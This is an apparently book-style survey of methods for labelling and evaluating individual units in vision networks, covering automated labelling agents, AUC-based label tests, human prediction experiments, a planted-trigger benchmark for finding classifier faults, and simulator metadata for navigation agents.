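MAIA, by Shaham and colleagues (2024), equips a vision-language model with tools for experimenting on a unit. *AnyBottle* (2026) prints the instructions for a compact version. The model can request the unit's top-activating images, generate images from text, edit existing images and measure the unit's activation on any of them. It writes a short program for each experiment, then uses the results to update its hypotheses. If it hasn't settled on a label after 25 rounds, it is told to conclude.

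Editing helps with problems like the bird on the branch, because MAIA can remove the branch and measure the activation again. A later agent, SAIA, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), keeps the variables from earlier experiments so that later experiments can use them.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, replace the free choice of experiments with a fixed loop. It needs the unit's activations, but no gradients:

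1. Measure the unit's average activation on 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Put the names of the five highest classes and five random ones on a scoreboard.
2. Generate images for these ten labels and replace their scores with the unit's mean activation on the generated images.
3. Show the scoreboard to a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ask for one new label of one to three words.
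4. Generate five images of the new label with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), varying the camera angle and lighting.
5. Add the label to the scoreboard with the unit's mean activation on these images as its score.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been ten rounds.
7. Ask the language model for a more general label that covers the top three, and score it in the same way.
8. Return the label with the highest score.

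Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record for unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained to classify scenes. The best starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the second round, the language model suggested a flat surface as the common property, which scored only 0.11. In the third, its suggestion of "weightlifting" scored 1.46. No remaining round produced a score close to that, and the general label, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

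Three of the ten rounds repeated labels from the starting list, possibly because the list of forbidden answers contains only the model's own earlier proposals. The final label also doesn't explain the first result, that pool tables activated the unit more than dumbbells did. The unit may have a second role that the loop stopped testing for once "weightlifting" scored well.

### Testing a label with generated images

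*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests labels from any of these methods. It generates images with the label as the prompt, then compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on control images, which are ordinary photographs from the classes the network learned. If the label is good, the generated images should activate the unit clearly more than the controls do.

The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). As a threshold moves down from the highest activation, the curve plots the share of generated images above it against the share of control images above it. The area equals the share of all pairs of one generated and one control image in which the generated image has the higher activation. An AUC of 1 means that every generated image has a higher activation than every control image, and 0.5 is expected for an unrelated label.

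Suppose that the label "black spots" produces three images with activations of 4, 6 and 9, and that three control images have activations of 1, 2 and 5. There are nine pairs:

| | Generated: 4 | Generated: 6 | Generated: 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: 1 | higher | higher | higher |
| Control: 2 | higher | higher | higher |
| Control: 5 | lower | higher | higher |

The generated image has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9 ≈ 0.89. It would stay the same if the activation of 9 were 90, because the AUC depends only on the order of the activations. Kopf and colleagues therefore also report the mean activation difference (MAD), which is the average activation for the generated images minus the average for the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the controls. In this example, the MAD is (6.33 − 2.67)/2.08 ≈ 1.8, and changing the 9 to 90 would raise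 it to 14.7.

Kopf and colleagues checked the test on output units, whose correct labels are known. For ResNet-18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98, while randomly chosen ones averaged 0.47. This is an easy check because names like "coffee mug" and "submarine" have little in common, so it doesn't show that the test can distinguish "dog" from "Dalmatian".

### LINE against CLIP-Dissect and INVERT

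Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, DnD and INVERT on 100 units from each of six networks. INVERT, from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) by Bykov and colleagues, uses labelled photographs but no masks. It chooses the class, or logical combination of classes, whose pictures the unit best separates from the rest, and tests whether the match could be due to chance. In this comparison, INVERT could use only single classes.

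The last column of the table uses real photographs instead of generated images. It gives the correlation between a unit's activations on the photographs and scores from another image-text model, SigLIP, for how well each photograph fits the label.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, best starting label only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE with another image generator | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
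| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE has the highest average on all three measures, but the loop contributes less to its lead than one might expect. Without the loop, choosing the best label from the starting scoreboard already gives an AUC of 0.90, and the loop adds almost nothing to the correlation. The language model supplied the winning label for only about a quarter of the units.

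The comparison also favours LINE in two ways. First, LINE starts from the ImageNet class names, while CLIP-Dissect had to use its default list of common words, and the experiments on the output layer show how much the list matters. Second, LINE chooses labels by the activations of SDXL images, and CoSy then tests them with SDXL images. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, FLUX, its AUC fell to 0.93, still well above the scores of the other methods. The shared generator therefore explains only a small part of the lead.

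DnD did better on correlation than its AUC suggests. It had a higher correlation than LINE on both networks trained to classify scenes (0.064 against 0.051, and 0.057 against 0.036). DnD's averages also include two vision transformers on which a bug affected its cropping. But all the correlations are tiny. A label can describe images that activate a unit strongly and still predict very little about the unit's activations on ordinary photographs.

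### What a high AUC leaves open

A label may be too broad even if its AUC is high. Suppose that a unit's activation is 9 for Dalmatians, 2 for other dogs and below 1 for everything else. Images generated from the label "dog" would activate the unit more strongly than almost every control image, so the AUC would be close to 1. Someone reading the label would wrongly expect a poodle to activate the unit strongly.

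A label can also get a high AUC while missing a second role of the unit, because all the generated images come from the label. Channel 136 of ResNet-50, for example, responds to both snow and dogs. If 10 of 100 control images showed dogs, and all ten activated the channel more than every generated picture of skiing, the AUC for "skiing" could still be 0.90. Dogs actually activate the channel less than skiing does, so they would lower the AUC even less.

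LINE's results show this insensitivity. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined the top three labels on the scoreboard with "and", the average AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96, but the correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072. The added labels evidently described something about the units that the AUC barely reflects.

An image generator adds things that the label doesn't mention, such as smoke around a volcano, and these could activate the unit rather than the volcano itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs and measured the activation again. For units labelled "volcano" and "steam train", the activation fell almost to zero. But the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or altered something else, so a person had to inspect the results.

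### Several weighted concepts for one unit

Oikarinen and Weng designed Linear Explanations to describe all of a unit's activations, including the weaker ones. The method predicts the activation on a picture x from several concepts c, each with its own weight w:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

P(c | x) is the probability that picture x contains concept c. Oikarinen and Weng take it from existing labels or from SigLIP, whose scores they convert into probabilities using labelled photographs. They fit the weights on 70% of the pictures with a penalty that drives most of them to zero. A search then adds the most useful concepts one at a time and stops at ten, or when another concept would hardly improve the prediction.

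For channel 136, the explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If a picture has a probability of 0.9 for "snowmobile", 0.5 for "sled" and 0 for "ski", these terms add up to a predicted activation of 2.50 + 0.99 = 3.49. Because the method fits the whole range, it can also include the dogs, which the single-label methods missed.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations by having a different SigLIP model use them to predict activations on held-out photographs. For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Linear Explanations reached 0.29 with existing labels and 0.38 with SigLIP. Using related models to write and test the explanations could have favoured the SigLIP version, but it still scored highest when the test used a model from another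 family. These figures aren't comparable with those from the LINE experiment, since CLIP-Dissect's correlation on the same layer was only 0.033 there.

A stricter test replaces the unit's activation with the one predicted from its description and measures how much the network's loss changes. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.022 and Linear Explanations scored 0.073. Allowing several concepts per unit, as Linear Explanations does, more than tripled the score, but the descriptions still captured very little of what the units contributed to the classifications.

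### Units that may have no clear function

One possible reason for such low scores is that some units have no function that a short description could capture. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, object that most methods produce a label for every unit regardless. Their method, SIEVE, can decline to do so:

1. Divide the 99th percentile of the unit's activations by their median, and exclude the unit if the ratio is below a threshold, usually 10. A low ratio means that the strongest activations are not far above the ordinary ones.
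2. Take the 20 top-activating images, crop them to the activating regions and group similar crops.
3. Use CLIP to choose two labels from a fixed list for each group.
4. Generate images from each label and calculate the activation rate, the share of them that activate the unit more than 99% of the original photographs do.
5. Discard labels with a rate below the average.

For unit 162 of ResNet-18, the top images suggested two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so SIEVE kept only the second. The activation rate is a more demanding test than the AUC because an image has to reach the unit's top 1% of activations, not just activate the unit more than a typical control does.

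On ResNet-50, SIEVE's average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. But Ji and colleagues calculated SIEVE's average after discarding labels with low rates, which raises the average without improving any label. Without this filtering, SIEVE averaged 72.9%. That figure still excludes the units that failed SIEVE's first step, while CLIP-Dissect had to label every unit.

A low activation rate can also result from poor generated images. On a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's rate was 75.5% and CLIP-Dissect's was 43.2%, both well below their rates on a network trained on ordinary scenes. The generated images differed visibly from real aerial images, so some correct labels probably failed the check.

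The ratio in the first step is a questionable measure of whether a unit has a function. A unit that tracked the brightness of a picture would respond to most photographs and have a low ratio, even though its function would be clear. Ablating the excluded units would show whether the network needs them. In the ablation they describe in most detail, Ji and colleagues instead removed a unit they could label, number 39 in ResNet-50, which responds to cats' eyes. This mainly reduced the accuracy for cats and their relatives.

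## Testing whether the images explain the unit

If an image explains a unit, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict how the unit will respond to pictures they haven't seen. When Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with other methods, they asked people to rate how clear the images looked. Prediction is a stricter test, and a researcher can check a prediction, unlike a rating, by running the network on the new picture and measuring the unit's activation.

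Some predictions are easy to get right by common sense, so a fair test also needs people who make the same predictions without the images. How much the images help is the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, turned this standard into a two-choice task. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that weakly activated it. The participant then chose which of two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation ranking and one from the bottom, should activate the channel more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*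 (2017).

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, but did little better than chance without references. When they were right, they were about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

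| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64 | 73 |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72 | 91 |
| The same 18 images, first experiment | 82 | 92 |

Photographs did better than synthetic images in every arrangement, but how much better is less certain. Accuracy with 18 synthetic images was ten points lower in the second experiment than in the first. The margin of error on each figure was only 4 points, so the drop was probably due to some difference between the experiments, such as the people or the channels, rather than to chance.

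In the second experiment, people familiar with convolutional networks did no better than people who weren't, so the synthetic images don't seem to require training to read. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen channels with channels picked for their clear synthetic images. The picked channels were only slightly easier, and the difference could have been due to chance.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the new pictures are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit responds to natural pictures, which seems right. A more serious weakness is that the new pictures come from the two ends of the ranking. In the earlier eight-picture example, anyone choosing between a Dalmatian and the empty beach would choose correctly, whether they believed the channel detected Dalmatians, dogs or spots. Borowski and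 colleagues made the task easy on purpose, to measure the most the images could help, and they warn that the results may not hold for less extreme pictures.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

The main argument for synthetic images is that, unlike photographs, they isolate what causes a unit to activate. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use this.

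Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, and had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Each copy had a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered with a uniform colour. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. If the photograph shows a dog, someone who has learned that the channel responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the dog's eyes are still visible, even if the square hides the rest of its face.

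Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 323 people through a crowdsourcing site and kept 50 careful participants for each of five conditions. Each person made 18 choices. People were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 67% of the time with nine synthetic images. They did about as well with photographs, with a mix of five photographs and four synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. All four kinds of reference improved accuracy significantly, but the differences among them were not significant.

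The low accuracies are unlikely to be due to careless participants, since two of the researchers did the whole task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. Simple rules did nearly as well as people with reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible was correct about 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform region.

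This is fairly strong evidence that the synthetic images didn't convey causes better than photographs, at least for causes that a square can isolate. The square covers about a sixth of a picture 224 pixels wide, so it often hides the eyes and the snout together, and then understanding the unit more precisely wouldn't help a person choose. Some choices were also hard because the two activations were nearly equal, and accuracy tended to rise with the difference between them. People did well on a few channels, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were close to chance on many others.

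### Larger networks and less extreme pictures

These experiments used a network from 2014, and newer ones might be expected to be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it may be less likely to store several features in one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions that are more like human ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) therefore repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. The training sets ranged from about a million pictures to 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

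People scored around 80% on all nine networks when the references were photographs. No network was easier than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet varied much more, from about 60% to 85%, and did not predict people's scores.

Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on. They left out the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make such images for them. Synthetic images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far better. Optimisation is less likely to find meaningless noise that activates a network trained this way.

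For two networks, the researchers also made the task harder. They kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme parts of the ranking, beginning with the 99th percentile. In a collection of 50,000 pictures, a photograph at that percentile would still be among the 500 that activate the unit most, but accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. Accuracy fell further with new photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people understood well in the easy task were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder tasks.

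The harder task would be unfair if the less extreme photographs activated the unit for a different reason than the references did. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations form a single smooth distribution without a separate peak at the top. But a smooth distribution can combine two roles, such as snow and dogs in channel 136 of ResNet-50. A second role would explain why people fail on some units, but the reference images are meant to explain the unit, and they would still leave that role out.

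### What the two-photograph task measures

Human experiments are expensive. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take over 200,000 answers and cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a network trained to judge how similar two pictures look to people. For each new photograph q, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If Δ(q) is this difference, q⁺ the photograph that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the other one, the probability of a correct choice is

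p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.5. Then Δ is 0.3 for q⁺ and −0.2 for q⁻, a gap of 0.5. The paper gives α as 0.16, but multiplying the gap by 0.16 could not produce a p above 0.66, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1. The paper reports scores of 0.99, so the program presumably divides the gap by 0.16. In this example, that gives p = σ(3.1) ≈ 0.96.

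The scores' correlation with the earlier measurements of human accuracy was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. The highest correlation expected for individual units was about 0.82, since each human score came from only about 30 answers. The researchers then used the program to choose the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the score tended to be lower for networks that classified pictures more accurately.

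DreamSim compares only how pictures look and uses no information about the unit. It predicts human accuracy almost as well as possible, which suggests that people may also solve the task largely by choosing the photograph that looks more like the references. If so, a high score would show that the pictures that activate a unit most strongly resemble each other, but not that anyone has understood which of their shared properties activates the unit.

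People can also succeed by elimination, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They reran the task on two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly activating references with pictures from the exact middle of each unit's ranking, which contain little information about the unit. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing, because people could still see the weakly activating pictures. If those show corn, for example, a person can rule out the new photograph that contains corn.

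The new baselines reverse the order of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, but measured from the new baselines, the gain was only 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer. The small differences between networks in the earlier experiment are therefore unreliable. Knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is still informative, as the benefit of bottom images in the RecSAEI benchmark showed, but it shouldn't count in favour of the strongly activating images.

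Participants in Colin and colleagues' task saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps marking where the feature was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, with no second photograph to rule out. A click scores 0.5 where the new photograph's heatmap equals its average value, and the score rises with the value's percentile to 1 at the maximum. If the average is at the 80th percentile and the click at the 95th, the click is three quarters of the way from the average to the maximum and scores 0.875.

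In a second task, other participants wrote a description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After quality checks, about 13,400 answers from 377 people remained, covering SAE features from six vision transformers. The table gives the clicking score as a percentage.

| Network | Training | Clicking score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
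| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, the network on which they clicked least accurately, which is a good reason not to rely on ratings of clarity. The four networks trained without class labels all scored below ViT-B, which is the same size, so newer and more general networks were again no easier to understand.

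Networks whose features were active in smaller regions had higher clicking scores. The correlation between concentration and score was 0.91, although it rests on only six networks. The scoring doesn't explain this pattern, because it puts networks with concentrated features at a disadvantage. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but a random click averages less than that when a feature is concentrated in a small region (0.35 in the example above). Because every participant saw the synthetic image and the photographs together, the experiment doesn't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

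### Finding a fault that the test pictures miss

In the experiments so far, the new photographs came from the same collection as the references. Photographs are bound to do well in such a test, but they can't reveal a response to something the collection lacks. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether synthetic images can. They used a ResNet-50 with 12 planted faults, each of which made the network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger appeared. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network classify the picture as a bullfrog. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures was only 2.9 points lower than before, which gives no reason to suspect emojis.

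The triggers were four small pictures, such as the emoji, four visual styles that affected the whole image, such as wood grain, and four everyday objects, such as a fork. The everyday objects are less well hidden than the other triggers, because some ordinary photographs contain forks. A researcher who ranked photographs by their score for "cicada", the wrong answer linked to forks, might notice the forks.

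For every fault, each method produced 100 images meant to cause the wrong answer, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten most effective. Participants looked at these ten and chose which of eight pictures the images resembled. One of the eight showed the trigger, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Since the researchers know the trigger, they can tell whether an interpretation is right, which is rarely possible with a unit that a network has learned by itself.

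The comparison covered seven existing methods. Four were versions of activation maximisation, which differed in how they represented the image and in whether they maximised the class score or the ten inner units that contributed most to it. The most successful method on average was one of the other three, robust feature-level adversaries. It adjusts the inner activations of an image generator to produce a patch that causes the wrong answer in many different photographs. This may give it an advantage over the usual synthetic images, because the generator keeps the patch close to natural images and because the patch, like the trigger, has to work among the other contents of a photograph.

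According to *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023), combinations of methods succeeded more often than any one method, and styles were the hardest triggers to find. A likely reason is that several of the methods search for a compact patch, while a style covers the whole picture. Weak faults can't explain the difficulty, because the style triggers caused the wrong answer in 82% to 100% of test pictures, compared with 31% to 43% for the everyday objects.

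Casper and colleagues also tested 16 methods for making saliency maps on pictures that already contained the trigger. Most marked its location little or no better than a program that only marks edges. Synthetic images were more useful, even though making them required no picture of the trigger.

The benchmark is easier than a real search for faults. The methods were given the affected class, whereas an investigator might have to examine all 1,000. The triggers were objects and patterns that most people recognise, but a fault that arises during ordinary training may not have such a recognisable trigger. Participants also chose from eight options and never had to name a trigger unaided. The results nevertheless support the idea that synthetic images can suggest what to look for when no available photograph does, which the prediction experiments could not have shown.

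### Following a synthetic image through the layers

A synthetic image of a cat may produce a high "cat" score for other reasons than a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check for this that doesn't need human participants. They used the output units of InceptionV1, since each has a known meaning, namely its class. They then made synthetic images for these units with the 2017 method and compared activations in every layer:

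1. Compare photographs of the same class, such as two cats. Their similarity is the most one could expect of a good synthetic image.
2. Compare photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. Their similarity is what unrelated pictures have in common.
3. Compare photographs of a class with the synthetic image for that class.
4. Rescale the third similarity so that the first becomes 1 and the second becomes 0.

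They measured similarity with the rank correlation, which is high if the same entries of the layer are strongly active for both images. If a layer's average correlation is 0.6 for two cats, 0.2 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.3 for a cat and the synthetic cat, the rescaled similarity is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25.

The result was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of cats were about as similar to synthetic cats as to photographs of pizzas. Similarity rose only in the last third, where some rise is unavoidable because the optimisation raises the class score at the end of the network. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

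Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes photographs. They accept that a synthetic image may differ from photographs in fine textures, and so may activate the early layers differently. But the middle layers contain units for parts of objects, and a good synthetic image of a cat should activate the units for ears and paws.

The check gives good reason to doubt that the synthetic cat reaches its score in the way a real cat does, but it doesn't settle whether the image is informative to a person. A line drawing of a cat would probably activate many early and middle units differently from a photograph, yet a viewer would still correctly infer from it that the unit detects cats. The published results also cover only one method and the output units of one network, so images for inner units might do better.

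Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, so a method can pass it and still mislead. This matters for newer methods with priors designed to keep images natural. If VITAL did better on the check, that would be partly by design, because it steers the network's inner activations towards those of real pictures. A test of prediction would have to confirm the improvement.

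The same researchers found that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images mislead while its accuracy barely changes. They therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on such images for networks that someone else trained.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues prove that neither better optimisation nor a better prior can guarantee correct predictions. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on an image x, and let both the activation and every pixel lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that activation maximisation works perfectly, so we have the images with the highest and lowest activations and know those activations, f_max and f_min. We want a rule that uses the two images and their activations to predict f(x) for every other image.

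One rule always works to some extent. If we predict the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image, the error is never more than half the range:

|f(x) − prediction| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem is that no other rule has a better guarantee if all we know is that f is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its error on a dataset. For any rule and any such f, there is another function f′ of the same kind, with the same two images and the same two activations, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input x. By a second theorem, we can't even be sure of telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

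An example with two pixels shows why. Suppose that f(x) = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Whatever w is, the activation is lowest (0) when both pixels are black and highest (1) when both are white, so these two images give no information about w. If only the first pixel is white, the activation equals w, which could be 0.1 or 0.9. If f were a linear function of a single pixel, the two extreme images would determine it, because two points determine a straight line.

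The result therefore depends on what we know about the function:

| What we know about f | Can the extremes guarantee a good prediction? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No |
| It never falls as any pixel gets brighter | No |
| It is linear, up to a constant, in two or more pixels | No |
| It changes by at most a known amount per unit of distance | Only whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or minimum, and only if that amount is small |
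| It is linear, up to a constant, in one pixel | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The answer for linear functions also depends on the limits placed on the image. Under the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used, the maximum and minimum determine a linear unit, because the image that activates it most is proportional to its weights. This result doesn't extend to deep networks, whose activations can rise and fall almost arbitrarily between the extremes.

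The theorem proves that a misleading counterpart f′ exists, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce it. It is therefore consistent with the first experiment, in which people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images. Those people also had several images per channel and a lifetime of experience with how pictures vary, neither of which the theorem takes into account. The argument applies to photographs too, since knowing only those with the highest and lowest activations would leave the rest of an unknown function just as undetermined.

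### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues still consider synthetic images a useful tool for analysing a network. They recommend using them to explore what a unit might respond to, but not to confirm it, and advise researchers to combine them with photographs from a dataset. Olah and colleagues, who developed the version of the method that most of these experiments tested, wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" (quoted by Geirhos and colleagues). Their later work on InceptionV1 used photographs alongside synthetic images.

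This reply meets the objection that an image of the maximum can't describe a whole unit. It is less convincing as a defence of the images' practical value, because people in the occlusion experiment who saw both kinds of image did no better than those who saw only photographs. However, the people who saw both kinds saw fewer of each, and they could not run their own tests. A researcher who sees cats, foxes and cars among the synthetic images for unit 55 can collect photographs of each, measure the unit's activations and discard any suggestion that fails.

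## What a simulator records and why these methods leave it unused

The networks in the experiments so far classified photographs, which come with a class label or, at best, masks that people drew by hand. A navigation agent is a program that controls a virtual camera and chooses at each step whether to turn, move ahead or stop, in order to find a named object or reach given coordinates. Its network contains units like those of a classifier, but its pictures come from a simulator, which also has data about the room shown in each picture.

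### The record of one time step

AI2-THOR is a simulator of furnished rooms from the Allen Institute for AI. As *AI2-THOR* (2017) describes, a Python program sends an action to a game engine, which carries it out and returns an "event". According to Allen Institute for AI's *environment state*, the online guide to these events, each one can contain:

- the colour image from the agent's camera
- a depth map, which gives the distance in metres to the surface behind each pixel
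- a mask for every object in the image
- the agent's position, heading and camera tilt
- the position, rotation and condition of every object in the room, including objects outside the image
- whether the last action succeeded, and if not, why

The researcher has to turn on depth maps and masks at the start. Reachable positions require a separate query because finding them takes time. The simulator searches a grid of points on the floor and returns those the agent can reach.

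The guide lists no field for past visits, so researchers have to compute them from logged positions. Dwivedi and colleagues record whether the agent has been at a position before, whether it has been there with the same heading, and whether it has been there with the same heading and camera tilt. They also turn the list of reachable points into facts relative to the agent by checking 12 directions at distances of two, four and six grid steps. A location counts as reachable if a reachable grid point lies within g/√2 of it, where g is the grid spacing. This is the distance from the centre of a grid square to its corners, so every location on an open floor is close enough to a grid point to count.

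Here is an invented time step for an agent that is looking for a bowl, with a grid spacing of 0.25 m:

| Record | Value at step 212 | How the researcher gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 224 × 224 pixels | Every step |
| Depth map | From 0.7 m (a chair) to 4.2 m (the far wall) | Every step, if switched on |
| Mask of the bowl | 60 pixels | Every step, if switched on |
| Agent's position and heading | x = 1.25, z = −0.50, facing 90° | Every step |
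| Bowl's position | x = 3.25, z = −0.50, 2.1 m from the camera | Every step |
| Bowl "visible" | False | Every step |
| Last action | Move ahead, failed because of the chair | Every step |
| Location 0.5 m ahead reachable | No | Separate query and a calculation |
| Position visited before | Yes, at step 37 | Calculation from earlier steps |
| Distance from the start | 2.5 m | Calculation from earlier steps |

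The bowl covers 60 pixels of the image, yet its "visible" entry is false. The Allen Institute for AI explains that, by default, an object counts as visible only if it is within 1.5 m of the agent and nothing blocks the view. Someone who read the entry as "appears in the picture" would label the frame wrongly, so the mask is a safer way to check whether an object appears in the image.

Habitat, another simulator, keeps a similar record. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) lists colour, depth, object masks, surface directions, the motion of each pixel between frames, contact, and the agent's position and heading. Each task also comes with a starting position, a goal and optionally the shortest path between them. A "collision" label means something different in Habitat than in AI2-THOR. In AI2-THOR, a blocked move fails and leaves everything as it was, while in Habitat the agent may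 slide along the wall and end up somewhere else.

These records take less work to produce than manual labels, but they still take computing time. On one graphics processor, Habitat produced 4,093 colour images per second at a width of 128 pixels, and 2,050 per second when it also produced depth.

### What Dwivedi and colleagues claim

Dwivedi and colleagues write that existing methods for interpreting image classifiers are useful for studying agents but "do not take into account the rich metadata" of simulated worlds, such as perfect segmentation, depth maps and precise object positions. They cite Network Dissection, Net2Vec, the visualisation tools of Yosinski and colleagues, and a method that synthesises images with a generator (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*).

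The claim that these methods do not use a simulator's records is weaker than the claim that they cannot. It would be true even if every one of them could accept such records but nobody had yet supplied them. The practice has been slow to change. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), which studies agents that follow written instructions, still finds that researchers developed interpretability methods mainly on tasks such as image classification, and that few works analyse what happens inside navigation agents.

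For segmentation, the claim is misleading even in its weak form, since Network Dissection and Net2Vec were built around segmentation masks. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge this later in the same paper, where they object that each new concept requires new masks. They also note that simulators already provide these masks, and argue that new methods are necessary because the metadata covers far more than objects. This argument is better than the one in their introduction, but how far it holds depends on the method.

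### Attaching the record to ranked images

Ranking images uses only one number per image, the unit's activation. If the images come from a simulator, each can be stored with the simulator's record of it. The ranking stays the same, but the researcher can then count how many of the top images have a given property instead of judging by eye.

A count of how often something occurs in a unit's top-activating frames has to be compared with how often it occurs in all frames. Suppose that the way ahead is blocked in 60 of a unit's 100 top-activating frames (the numbers are invented). If it is blocked in 15% of all frames, the unit may well respond to obstacles. If it is blocked in 55% of all frames, because the agent spends most of its time facing furniture, the count is almost no evidence that the unit does. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so an agent that stands in front of one wall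 for 30 steps could supply 30 of the 100 frames. Taking at most one frame from each episode avoids this.

The records also help with the problem of the bird on the branch. When a researcher can't tell whether a unit responds to a bowl or to the table beneath it, they can search the masks for frames that contain only one of them. If there are none, the agent can walk to a spot where only the table is in view.

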